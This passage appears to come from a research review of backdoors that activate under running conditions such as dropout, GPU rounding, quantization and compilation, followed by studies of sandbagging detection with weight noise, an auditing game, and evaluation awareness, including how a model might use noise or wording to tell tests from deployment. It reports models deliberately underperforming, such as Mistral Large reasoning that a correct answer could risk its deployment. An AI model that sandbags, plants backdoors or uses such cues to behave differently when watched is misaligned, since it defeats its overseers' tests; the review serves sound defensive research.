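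If dropout turns off each neuron with probability r, and the supplier has chosen n neurons in one layer, the backdoor activates with probability rⁿ per query. A dropout rate of 0.1 and three neurons give 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A single neuron at a rate of 0.001 gives the same probability but disturbs the network much less, because dropout removes one activation in a thousand instead of one in ten. Salem and colleagues used the single-neuron setting in their main tests.

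They trained ten models on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). They sent each test image to the model 5,000 times and counted a success if any of the answers was the target label. The success rate was almost 100% on all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary queries was 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on CelebA, about 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points lower than for clean models.

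On CIFAR-10, the success rate was about 46% after 500 queries, 80% after 1,500 and 92% after 2,500. These results fit the formula for the chance of at least one activation in N queries, 1 − 0.999^N, which gives 39%, 78% and 92%. The higher observed rates at 500 and 1,500 queries probably come from the tenth of the images that already belong to the target class and count as successes from the start. Including them raises the expected figures to 45%, 80% and 93%.

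A higher dropout rate activates the backdoor sooner but makes the classifier visibly unstable. On CelebA, with one chosen neuron and a rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on every image in fewer than 500 queries, but at most about 35% of the images kept a steady label between activations. Choosing more neurons made the classifier steadier but triggered the backdoor much less often. With fifty neurons at the same rate, the success rate was only 15% after 5,000 queries.

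A normal accuracy test would miss this backdoor. The backdoor never activates if testers switch dropout off. If they leave dropout on and test 10,000 CIFAR-10 images once each, they should expect about ten activations among some 800 ordinary errors. A tester who suspected a backdoor could send the model one picture several thousand times, see the same wrong label recur, and check whether other pictures sometimes get that label too. Salem and colleagues argue that the detectors of the time would fail because they look for a trigger in the input.

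The attack's weakness is that it requires dropout to stay on after training, contrary to normal practice. The supplier must therefore control the software that runs the model, or have a customer who randomly turns off activations for another reason, such as defending against adversarial images. A supplier who controls the software could also fix the random seed and count queries to predict exactly which one will activate the backdoor.

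### A label that depends on the GPU

The attack by Möller and colleagues needs no such control, because it relies on rounding differences between unmodified GPUs. These differences are normally far too small to affect a label, so the attacker changes the model's weights until one chosen picture lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

Suppose a development GPU computes a score of 8.000002 for "stop sign" and 8.000001 for "speed limit", and the production GPU, which rounds differently, computes the same two scores swapped. The development machine then returns the right label, while the production machine returns the wrong one. Pictures far from the decision boundary get the same label on both machines, because their top two scores differ by several points and the rounding changes only the sixth decimal place.

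Möller and colleagues tested five Nvidia GPU configurations: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 in a mode that divides it into several virtual GPUs. They attacked ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and ViT (a vision transformer), three vision models trained on ImageNet. For each pair of configurations they made 100 attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model and a randomly chosen picture.

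The attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair but one. The exception was ResNet-18 on the two A100 configurations, which gave bit-for-bit identical results and so left no difference to exploit. With the other two models, the virtual GPU rounded differently from the whole chip, which was enough for a backdoor. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

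Higher numerical precision did not prevent the attack, although it almost eliminated accidental variation in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The 94% figure comes from models that use 32-bit numbers. More precise arithmetic makes the rounding differences smaller, but an attacker can compensate by placing the picture closer to the boundary.

In ViT, moving the decision boundary close to the picture was enough for the attack to work in 56% of attempts, and small further adjustments to the weights raised this to 96%. To find out where the GPUs diverged, Möller and colleagues ran a model partway on one GPU, copied the activations to another and finished the run there. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, the gap between the two highest scores changed like a random walk from layer to layer until it crossed zero. In ViT, the first layer could account for most of the change, but the attack worked just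 as well on pairs of GPUs that computed this layer identically. This suggests that any remaining difference, however small, is enough.

An attacker can also target one configuration, so that the picture gets the wrong label on that configuration and the right label on all the others. A customer who compared several development machines would see them all agree, provided none had the targeted configuration. The attack succeeded in 64% to 99% of attempts. The lowest rates, from 64% to 69%, were for ViT on the H100, the RTX 6000 and the A40, while the rates for the other two models were all at least 90%.

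The attack works on only a few pictures at once. Its success rate stayed above 50% for up to four unrelated pictures in the same model and fell below that for five, because each picture needs its own local change to the decision boundary. The backdoor can therefore make the model fail on a particular face or road sign when it runs on the production hardware, but it cannot give the model a different general policy there. The hardware changes the answer directly, and nothing in these results suggests that the model represents which GPU it is running on.

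### Removing the hardware backdoor

Testing on the production hardware would reveal the wrong label only if the tests included the attacker's chosen picture, which could be any picture. Möller and colleagues therefore looked for defenses that work without knowing the chosen picture.

Adding enough random noise to the input disables the backdoors. They kept working with noise of up to about 1,000 units in the last place (one unit is the gap between one floating-point number and the next) and failed rapidly beyond that. For a 32-bit color value between 0.5 and 1, 1,000 units is about 0.00006, or roughly one sixty-fifth of a single color level. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 adds noise some 4,000 times larger.

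This defense removes the difference between GPUs, which is what the experiment measured, but the model may still give the wrong answer. If the noise is small, the picture is still close to the boundary, so a noisy copy may fall on the wrong side of it on any machine. The error would then appear at random in both testing and deployment, which at least gives testers a chance of seeing it.

Changing the batch size also changes the rounding, but its effect on the backdoor was unpredictable. Depending on the model, the GPUs and the batch size, the backdoor's success rate stayed near 100%, dropped to around 50% or 20%, or fell almost to zero. Running a 32-bit model partly in 16-bit arithmetic lowered the success rate more consistently, to about 25% for ViT, 20% for EfficientNetV2-S and 10% for ResNet-18.

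Fine-tuning worked best. After one training step on 256 ordinary images, 6.0% of the backdoors survived in ViT, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNetV2-S. After three steps, fewer than 1% survived in any of the three models. A training step probably moves the boundary by much more than a rounding error, so the picture is no longer close enough to it. Möller and colleagues recommend this defense, but they did not test it against an attacker who expects it and tries to build a more robust backdoor.

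Routines that make different GPUs round identically would remove the trigger if they covered the whole model. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse leaves small differences in the attention software, which might be enough for an attacker, since the attack on ViT needed only small ones.

Randomly silencing neurons activates the backdoor that Salem and colleagues built, while randomly changing the input disrupts the one that depends on exact rounding. A customer who added dropout at inference to protect against hardware backdoors could therefore activate a dropout backdoor. Adding noise is a safe precaution only if the customer also tests the model with that noise switched on.

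### Quantization and compilation

Quantizing a model's weights gives an attacker much more room to hide a backdoor than rounding differences between GPUs do. If the only permitted values are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes 0.1. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and an attacker can search them for one that behaves well. Customers often quantize a downloaded model themselves to fit it on a smaller machine, so they may inspect the well-behaved version and deploy the one that misbehaves.

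Researchers showed in 2021 that quantizing an image classifier can activate a backdoor. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), the backdoor needed a trigger in the picture, but the trigger had little effect until the customer quantized the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) showed that the default settings of two standard conversion tools, TFLite and PyTorch Mobile, could activate such a backdoor. A replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) found the same pattern, with success rates above 90% at 8 bits.

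*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended the attack to language models and removed the input trigger. An altered version of Phi-2 wrote secure code in 98.0% of test cases at full precision and in 18.5% after 8-bit quantization. At full precision, it wrote secure code more often than the original model (78.2%), which could make it more attractive to download. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes quantization as an implicit activation condition.

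In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. They loaded the same weights on two servers that differed only in the precision setting. The 16-bit server behaved normally, but the 4-bit server made the attacker's chosen call on every test prompt that contained the trigger. Such a call can take effect before anyone reads it.

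Compiling a model can also activate a backdoor. A compiler translates a model into faster code for a particular machine, often by merging operations. For example, it may replace 0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equal but can round differently. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that compilation changed the outputs of ordinary classifiers only minutely and altered none of the labels they checked. They then built classifiers that magnify the discrepancy when a small patch appears in the picture. The patch had no effect before compilation and almost always worked afterward, even though the compilers were official and unmodified.

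The table compares these backdoors with the dropout and hardware ones.

| Running condition | Source | Special input needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout left on | Salem and colleagues | No | Almost every image gets the target label at least once in 5,000 queries |
| Type of GPU | Möller and colleagues | No, but it affects only chosen images | GPUs disagree on the image in at least 94% of attempts for nearly all pairs |
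| Quantization of an image classifier | *Qu-ANTI-zation* | Yes | On CIFAR-10, 9% to 29% success at full precision, 96% to 100% at 4 bits |
| Quantization of a language model | Egashira and colleagues | No | Gemma-2b names a chosen brand in 0.13% of answers at full precision, 66% to 75% when quantized |
| Quantization of an agent | Liu and Yan | Yes | No success at full precision, 76% to 100% in the most favorable quantized format |
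| Compilation | Chen and colleagues | Yes | Chance level before compilation, 97% to 100% after |

The size of the numerical change helps explain what each backdoor can do. A difference between GPUs can change the model's answer only when its top two answers are nearly tied, so the attacker has to prepare each picture separately. Quantization changes most of the weights by far more than a rounding error, which is enough to make a language model recommend a restaurant or write insecure code in response to requests the attacker has never seen.

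Some of these attacks can be as selective as the hardware backdoor. When Chen and colleagues targeted one compiler on a GPU, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time with that combination and 10.8%, about chance, with each of five other combinations of compiler and processor. A developer who tested the compiled model on a CPU would still have missed the backdoor.

The most direct defense against a quantization backdoor is to test the quantized model, as Egashira and colleagues recommend. Such a backdoor is easier to test for than the hardware backdoor, because the harmful behavior appears on many ordinary prompts rather than on one secret picture. Testing is less reliable when the attack also needs an input trigger, as in Liu and Yan's agents.

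Random noise can help here too. Egashira and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of the altered Phi-2 before 8-bit quantization. At a standard deviation of 0.0001, the quantized model still wrote secure code only 32.6% of the time. At 0.001, it did so 97.5% of the time, with little change on the other benchmarks. At 0.01, the score on a coding test fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. This noise is added once, before deployment, rather than during inference, but it similarly disrupts a backdoor that depends on exact numbers.

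A newer attack, which plants a few unusually large weights that cause quantization to round other weights to zero, largely defeats this defense. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) found that noise of 0.001 cut the average success rates of three older attacks to at most 11% on each model and task, but lowered the newer attack's success rate only from 68.2% to 58.7%. Their own defense runs harmless prompts through the model, finds where quantization changes the computation most, and restores the full-precision result there. It reduced the newer attack's success rate to 0.3%, or to 6.9% in a version that needs only about 3% more memory. They did not test it against backdoors designed to evade it.

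Fine-tuning is less effective against the compiler backdoor than against the hardware one. In Chen and colleagues' tests on three classifiers, it reduced the compiler backdoor's success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above chance in each case. The compiler backdoor is a learned response to a patch, which may be harder to erase than the near tie between two scores that the hardware backdoor relies on.

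These attacks all alter only the model, but an attacker can also tamper with the tools that compile or run it. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that a malicious compiler inserts into a clean model, with 100% success and no loss of accuracy. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who alters both a language model and the chip it runs on. The chip detects the pattern that a trigger word produces in a few activations, then briefly changes others to switch on a response stored in the weights. The attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time. On a trusted chip the same weights give ordinary answers, so checking the model separately would reveal very little.

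### Planted triggers and self-formed policies

Somebody chose both the condition and the behavior in each of these backdoors. A model that formed its own policy would behave differently in deployment without anyone specifying this, perhaps because training had rewarded it or because it served some other goal the model had acquired. To base such a policy on noise, the model would have to detect the noise, connect it with deployment and have some reason to act on the connection. With a planted backdoor, the attacker works out which condition is common in deployment and rare in testing, and the model only has to respond to it.

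The planted backdoors show that a network can hold two behaviors with almost no loss of accuracy, and that tests under one running condition can miss behavior that appears under another. This can happen whether or not someone planted the second behavior, so good results at 16 bits are incomplete evidence for a customer who deploys the model at 4 bits, even when the supplier is honest.

These backdoors provide little evidence of how often such behavior would arise without an attacker. The attack on GPUs searches for weights that give different labels on two machines, which ordinary training does not do. A model trained on one type of GPU gets no reward for behaving differently on another. It is easier to imagine a model forming its own policy based on dropout or activation noise, because a model can encounter noise during training and some language models can report it. The LawZero experiments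 did not test whether any would act on it.

Running conditions sometimes change the answers of models that nobody has tampered with. Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face and deliberately searched for pictures on which the two leading scores were almost equal. For 31 of the models, they found a natural trigger, a set of pixels that made the label change after compilation at least 80% of the time, whatever values the other pixels had. These triggers were large. They are evidence of numerical fragility, with no sign that the changes serve any purpose.

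Researchers often plant bad behavior in a model so that they can study it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misalignment occurs naturally, researchers often don't know what the model is really doing and have trouble controlling for other influences. If they planted the behavior themselves, they know what a detection method should find.

The best-known example is the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, language models with a planted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behavior persisted through standard safety training, and that training against it sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. The hardware backdoor rarely survived one step of ordinary fine-tuning. How long a conditional behavior lasts seems to depend heavily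 on how the network encodes it, so we can't infer from either result how durable a policy would be if a model formed it on its own.

How a behavior is planted can also affect whether researchers find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 small language models with quirks planted by different training recipes. An interpretability tool that translates a model's activations into words recovered the quirk more successfully in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A detector's score on a damaged model may therefore poorly predict its score on a capable one, even when the planted behavior is the same.

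Only models without a planted trigger can provide evidence about policies that models form on their own. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests less useful. However, a conditional policy also requires the model to act differently when it recognizes a test, and the model may have recognized these tests from their content alone, without using noise, hardware or numerical precision.

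## Noise used in tests to expose deliberate underperformance

A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. One way to look for sandbagging is to add random noise to the model's weights. Testers would use this noise only in tests, so a model that noticed it would have evidence that it was being tested, whereas noise added as a defense would be evidence that it was deployed.

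Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed the method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They define sandbagging as strategic underperformance, deliberately caused by either the developer or the model. A developer might hide a model's abilities to avoid regulation, and a model with goals of its own might work out that a low score would serve them.

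### Why damage can raise a score

Random changes to the weights damage a model and are very unlikely to give it new knowledge. A model already performing as well as it can should therefore lose accuracy as the noise grows, apart from small gains by chance. A sandbagging model has the knowledge to answer correctly, but some mechanism makes it answer wrongly. If noise disrupts that mechanism before it destroys the knowledge, the model's score goes up.

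Suppose a model could answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly but deliberately answers only 40% correctly. A little noise might disrupt the underperformance and raise its score to 60%. More noise would disrupt its knowledge too, and the score would fall toward 25%, the level expected from guessing.

The test has four steps:

1. Run the benchmark without noise to get a baseline score, b.
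2. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each weight and run the benchmark again.
3. Repeat this while raising σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent.
4. Repeat the whole sweep with five different sets of random numbers, and divide the best score, m, by b.

The improvement ratio is m/b, so a rise from 40% to 60% gives 1.5. Because the best of about 500 runs is partly due to luck, even a model performing at full ability can have a ratio slightly above 1. In Tice and colleagues' tests, such models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14.

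### Three ways to induce underperformance

Tice and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science, school mathematics (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions, and hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security (WMDP).

Most of the models underperformed because the prompt told them to, for instance by getting about three quarters of the answers wrong. Two others were "password-locked", meaning they had been fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The last, Mistral Large, was told to do its best, but it also read a file saying that the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 5% in arithmetic. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios for prompted sandbagging, and the results for the other two methods.

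| Model and benchmark | Cause of underperformance | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Incentive in a file | 1.08 | 1.52 |

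The ratio is easy to misread when the baseline is very low. A rise from 7% to 72% would give a ratio of 10.29. But if noise merely scrambled the answers of a model that scored 7%, guessing alone would raise its score to about 25%, a ratio of 3.6, without revealing any knowledge. Testers therefore need to look at the scores as well as the ratio.

The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told the model to underperform. Its accuracy on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100% with two of the noise settings. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a two-thirds chance of getting each problem right would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 runs. Without noise, the model often wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk, but it never mentioned this incentive in the two perfect runs.

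The underperformance in this case also depended on details of the setup. The researchers wrote the model's earlier turns themselves, so in every run it had already opened the file. When they deleted a phrase about its answers being monitored, the model returned to full performance.

Tice and colleagues trained a small classifier on the ratios to detect sandbagging and tested it on models it had not seen. It was right about 96% of the time with five sets of random numbers and 85% with one. With a single set, a sandbagging model's ratio was higher than every ratio from the same model at full effort in 82% of cases overall, but in only 58% on GSM8K. The classifier was least accurate on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-small, at 90% each.

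Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks. The method depends on noise disrupting sandbagging more easily than it disrupts the ability being tested, and some abilities, such as advanced programming, may also be easy to disrupt.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a "blue team" had to find out which models were underperforming and on which tasks. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic.

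The red team made both sandbagging models by password-locking Llama-3.3-70B. One, Cedar, imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of task, so it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking exercises, often by formatting its commands wrongly. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of the list of available tools.

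The three benign models had features meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model with strangely low scores.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

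The blue team did not try noise. Researchers tested it after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and only on Cedar, Oak and the original Llama-3.3-70B. They found the results "generally not diagnostic of sandbagging". The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where it performed well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ranges overlap heavily. If the ratios follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify only about 62% of cases correctly.

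### Gains follow the shortfall, whatever its cause

To find what the gains tracked, Taylor and colleagues then measured how far each model's score on each task had fallen below that of the original Llama-3.3-70B. The correlation between this shortfall and the improvement ratio was 0.74. The trend was about the same with the password as without it, although a model given its password is no longer sandbagging. Any shortfall that remains is probably an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

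For example, Oak scored 80% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, with or without the password, compared with 88% for the original model. The red team had not trained Oak to underperform there, yet noise raised its score noticeably. Testers can therefore use noise to find that a model is capable of more than its score suggests, but they cannot tell from the gain whether the shortfall is deliberate.

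Part of the correlation may come from how the ratio is defined. The baseline score is its denominator, so a lower baseline increases both the shortfall and the ratio produced by any given gain. Three extra points give a ratio of 1.15 for a model that scores 20%, but only 1.04 for one that scores 80%. This effect would not make noise a way to detect intent, since it applies to deliberate and accidental shortfalls alike.

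Taylor and colleagues name two possible exceptions, Cedar on BIG-Bench Hard and Oak at tic-tac-toe, where the gains were large enough to be suggestive. The Oak result is hard to interpret because the paper's main text limits Oak's sandbagging to the hacking exercises, while an appendix also includes tic-tac-toe.

### Why the two studies disagree

The way the researchers added noise is probably not the reason. Taylor and colleagues added it through small adapter matrices instead of changing every weight directly, but Tice and colleagues did the same with their password-locked models. When Taylor and colleagues tried their version on models instructed to underperform, scores typically doubled, much as in the earlier study.

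A more likely reason is that Cedar and Oak had less hidden ability to recover. The password raised Cedar's score from 75% to 90% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 37% to 45% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so removing the sandbagging completely would give ratios of only 1.20 and 1.22. Noise produced ratios of up to 1.25 on these tasks, so it may have recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. The password had a larger effect on the hacking exercises, raising Cedar's score from 31% to 58%, a ratio of 1.87. The average ratio with noise was 1.094, so noise probably recovered only part of the hidden ability in most cases.

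The two studies also used different kinds of full-effort models for comparison. Most of Tice and colleagues' were ordinary released models with an ordinary prompt, so they had little suppressed ability for noise to recover. Cedar and Oak had been heavily fine-tuned, and even their unlocked versions sometimes performed worse than the original model, so noise could improve those too.

The results are compatible if noise detects underperformance in general. Tice and colleagues compared sandbagging models with models at full ability, and noise separated them well. Taylor and colleagues needed to separate deliberate from accidental shortfalls, and noise could not do this. A large gain under noise is therefore good evidence that a test has underestimated a model, but weak evidence that the model or its developer intended this. For a decision about safeguards, the underestimate may matter most,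 but determining whether a model is scheming also requires knowing the cause.

### Noise compared with other methods

The table summarizes how well the main methods worked on the models in the auditing game. The deception probes are simple classifiers that the blue team trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones using a model's activations.

| Method | Cedar and Oak | Models that were not sandbagging |
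|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | No sign in Cedar, weak signs in Oak | Harmless habits looked suspicious |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain for Cedar, 8 points for Oak on hacking | Often gained as much or more |
| Deception probes | Flagged Cedar but not Oak | Double negatives caused false alarms |
| Training to comply with harmful requests | No gain | No gain |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Full recovery on every sandbagged task | Sometimes gained, by 10 points for Baobab on GPQA Diamond |
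| Weight noise | Modest, inconsistent gains | Unlocked Cedar and Oak also gained; the three benign models were not tested |

Training on a single correct example was clearly the best way to recover hidden ability. It raised Oak's hacking score from 28% to 64%, well above the 41% reached with the password. But it had the same weakness as noise, because it also helped some benign models. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers train models on the task before measuring a dangerous ability.

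Noise needs no correct example, so testers can use it with any benchmark they already have, whereas a good demonstration may be impossible to write for an open-ended research task. Noise also worked on tasks with many steps, such as the hacking exercises, though the results there varied more. This partly answers Tice and colleagues' worry about harder tasks.

Testing with noise requires many runs. Tice and colleagues needed about 500 minutes on an A100 GPU for each combination of model and multiple-choice benchmark, and long tasks take much more time. Testers also need permission to change the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out, so an outside evaluator with only chat access cannot use the method.

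### A targeted alternative from 2026

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed one specific feature of the activations instead of adding random noise. They first used several methods to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sandbag on school science questions. One method used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt announced an evaluation.

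For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 40 questions in its honest state and in its sandbagging state. They averaged the activations for each state and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they set the activations' component along that direction to its honest value at a single layer. This restored most of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

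Timing explains many of the failures. In Tan and colleagues' account, early layers write an intention to sandbag along this direction, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. The next write can undo an edit made before the early layers have finished, and an edit made after the answer is determined is too late to change it. In another 15 runs, training had spread the change across many layers and the model's whole internal state, and the edit recovered almost nothing.

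The successful runs support an assumption behind the noise test, that underperformance can depend on something much narrower than the ability it hides. Tan and colleagues did not test noise, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the improvement ratios. Their edit also requires examples of the model answering honestly. An auditor who suspects a model but has never seen its full ability would lack these examples but could still use noise.

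### If a model could notice noise in its weights

Fornasiere and colleagues mention Tice and colleagues' method, but they disturbed only activations. No experiment described here tested whether models can also detect noise in their weights.

Adding Gaussian noise to a model's weights produces something like Gaussian noise in its activations. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and the noise adds a matrix E of independent Gaussian random numbers with standard deviation σ, the output becomes Wx + Ex. For any one input, each number in Ex is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

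The activation experiments used fresh noise for each token of a single sentence, while weight noise affects the whole prompt and stays the same throughout a benchmark run, so the same input always gets the same disturbance. A closer experiment could use noisy weights for one sentence and the original weights for the others, then extend the noise to the whole prompt.

If models could detect the noise, it would be only modest evidence of a test unless most tests used it. Suppose that a tenth of test sessions had noisy weights and no deployed sessions did, and that a model reported noise in 95.9% of noisy sessions and 12.6% of clean ones, as in the better results for activation noise. A report of noise would then be about 1.7 times as likely in a test as in deployment, which would raise the probability of a test from 50% to 62%. A report of no noise would raise the probability of deployment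 from 50% to only about 53%. Fornasiere and colleagues also cite a method that injects noise to detect made-up answers. If providers used something similar in deployment, noise would be weaker evidence of a test.

A high score under noise would still be good evidence of ability even if the model recognized the test, because recognizing a test does not supply the answers. A score that did not rise would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model had no hidden ability, that the noise had not disrupted the mechanism behind the underperformance, or that the model had recognized the test and continued to underperform.

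## Weighing the signal against the benefits of noise

One formula gives the strength of the evidence from noise, whether the noise points to deployment or to a test. Let noise be present in a share a of deployed sessions and a share b of tests, and let a detector, which may be the model itself, report noise in a share t of noisy sessions and a share f of clean ones. In deployment, a report comes either from a noisy session that the detector caught, with probability at, or from a false alarm in a clean session, with probability (1 − a)f. The same reasoning applies to tests, with b in place of a, so the likelihood ratio for a report of noise is

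LR = [at + (1 − a)f] / [bt + (1 − b)f].

The new odds of deployment are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. For a session with no report, the ratio uses 1 − t and 1 − f instead of t and f. The table starts from even odds and takes t = 0.959 and f = 0.126 from the experiments on activation noise. The last three columns give the probability of deployment.

| Where the noise is | Likelihood ratio | After a report | After no report | After a report from a perfect detector |
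|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of deployment, no tests | 7.6 | 88% | 4% | 100% |
| All of deployment, half of tests | 1.8 | 64% | 8% | 67% |
| All of deployment, all tests | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth of deployment, no tests | 1.7 | 62% | 47% | 100% |

With a perfect detector, the ratio is a/b. Better detection therefore helps little once noise is common in tests, and not at all when the noise is matched. It helps a lot when noise is rare in deployment and absent from tests, because most reports are then false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise the 62% in the last row to 91%.

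The column for no report shows a weakness of adding noise to only half of the tests. The noisy tests resemble deployment in this respect, but in the clean tests the model would usually detect no noise, and could then be 92% confident that it was in a test.

The starting odds matter too. If 99 of every 100 sessions are real use, a report of noise in the first row raises the probability of deployment only from 99% to 99.9%, while the absence of a report lowers it to 82%. The absence of noise would therefore be the more useful clue for a widely used model.

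The two rates summarize results across the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested and do not describe any one model. Most models had at least the first rate and none exceeded the second, so some would do better than this pair suggests. But both rates were measured with a direct question, and the first was measured under very strong noise. At the weakest strengths, the detection rate was at most 16.2%, so the ratio would be at most 1.3 and the probability at most 56%.

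### What the text already reveals

A model that can already identify a test from its wording gains less information from noise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can do this for tests in which an "auditor" model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the software tools. The researchers showed the tested model a transcript of such a test next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would choose the test half the time. GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

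On the same scale, if a model compared one noisy session with one clean one, using its yes-or-no reports and guessing when they agreed, it would pick the noisy session about 92% of the time. From the text alone, these four models choose correctly 86% to 99% of the time, so the text is already about as informative as strong noise. Both figures come from asking models directly, and Ahlqvist and colleagues regard theirs as close to an upper limit on what a model would recognize unprompted.

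Unprompted remarks are much rarer, and their frequency depends on the test. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra write a new final turn for each. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. In Apollo Research's purpose-built tests of deception and sabotage, Astra's rate was 41.1% at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

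A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of six open-weight models that separates test prompts from real ones. At the best layer of every model, a random test prompt scored as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and a prompt's score was only weakly correlated (below 0.19) with whether the answer gave such a sign.

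The measures disagree in larger models too. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared activation probes with follow-up questions to the model and a tool that translates activations into text. All three distinguished tests from real use, but their scores were only weakly correlated. Tests built from real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion. The probes scored them about the same as genuine sessions, while the other two methods still found a clear difference.

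### Format or context

Some of this apparent awareness may be a response to formatting. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's activations generalized to real test and deployment prompts, and took this as a sign that models represent the difference between the two. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained similar probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from real chats, then rewrote the chats as multiple-choice or word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. Rewriting the chats in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

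Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and context. Its error rate on the rewritten chats fell to 7.2%, and it recognized every conversational test prompt. This suggests the activations do contain information about context. However, all the real prompts came from one collection of chats, so the new probe may have learned to recognize that collection.

Larger models seem to rely less on formatting to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models of 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers. Below 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. Around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and roughly 35% were remembered benchmarks or inferences about the question's purpose. A model's stated reasons may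 not be its real ones, but if the trend holds, tidying a test's format will do less to disguise it from a large model than from a small one.

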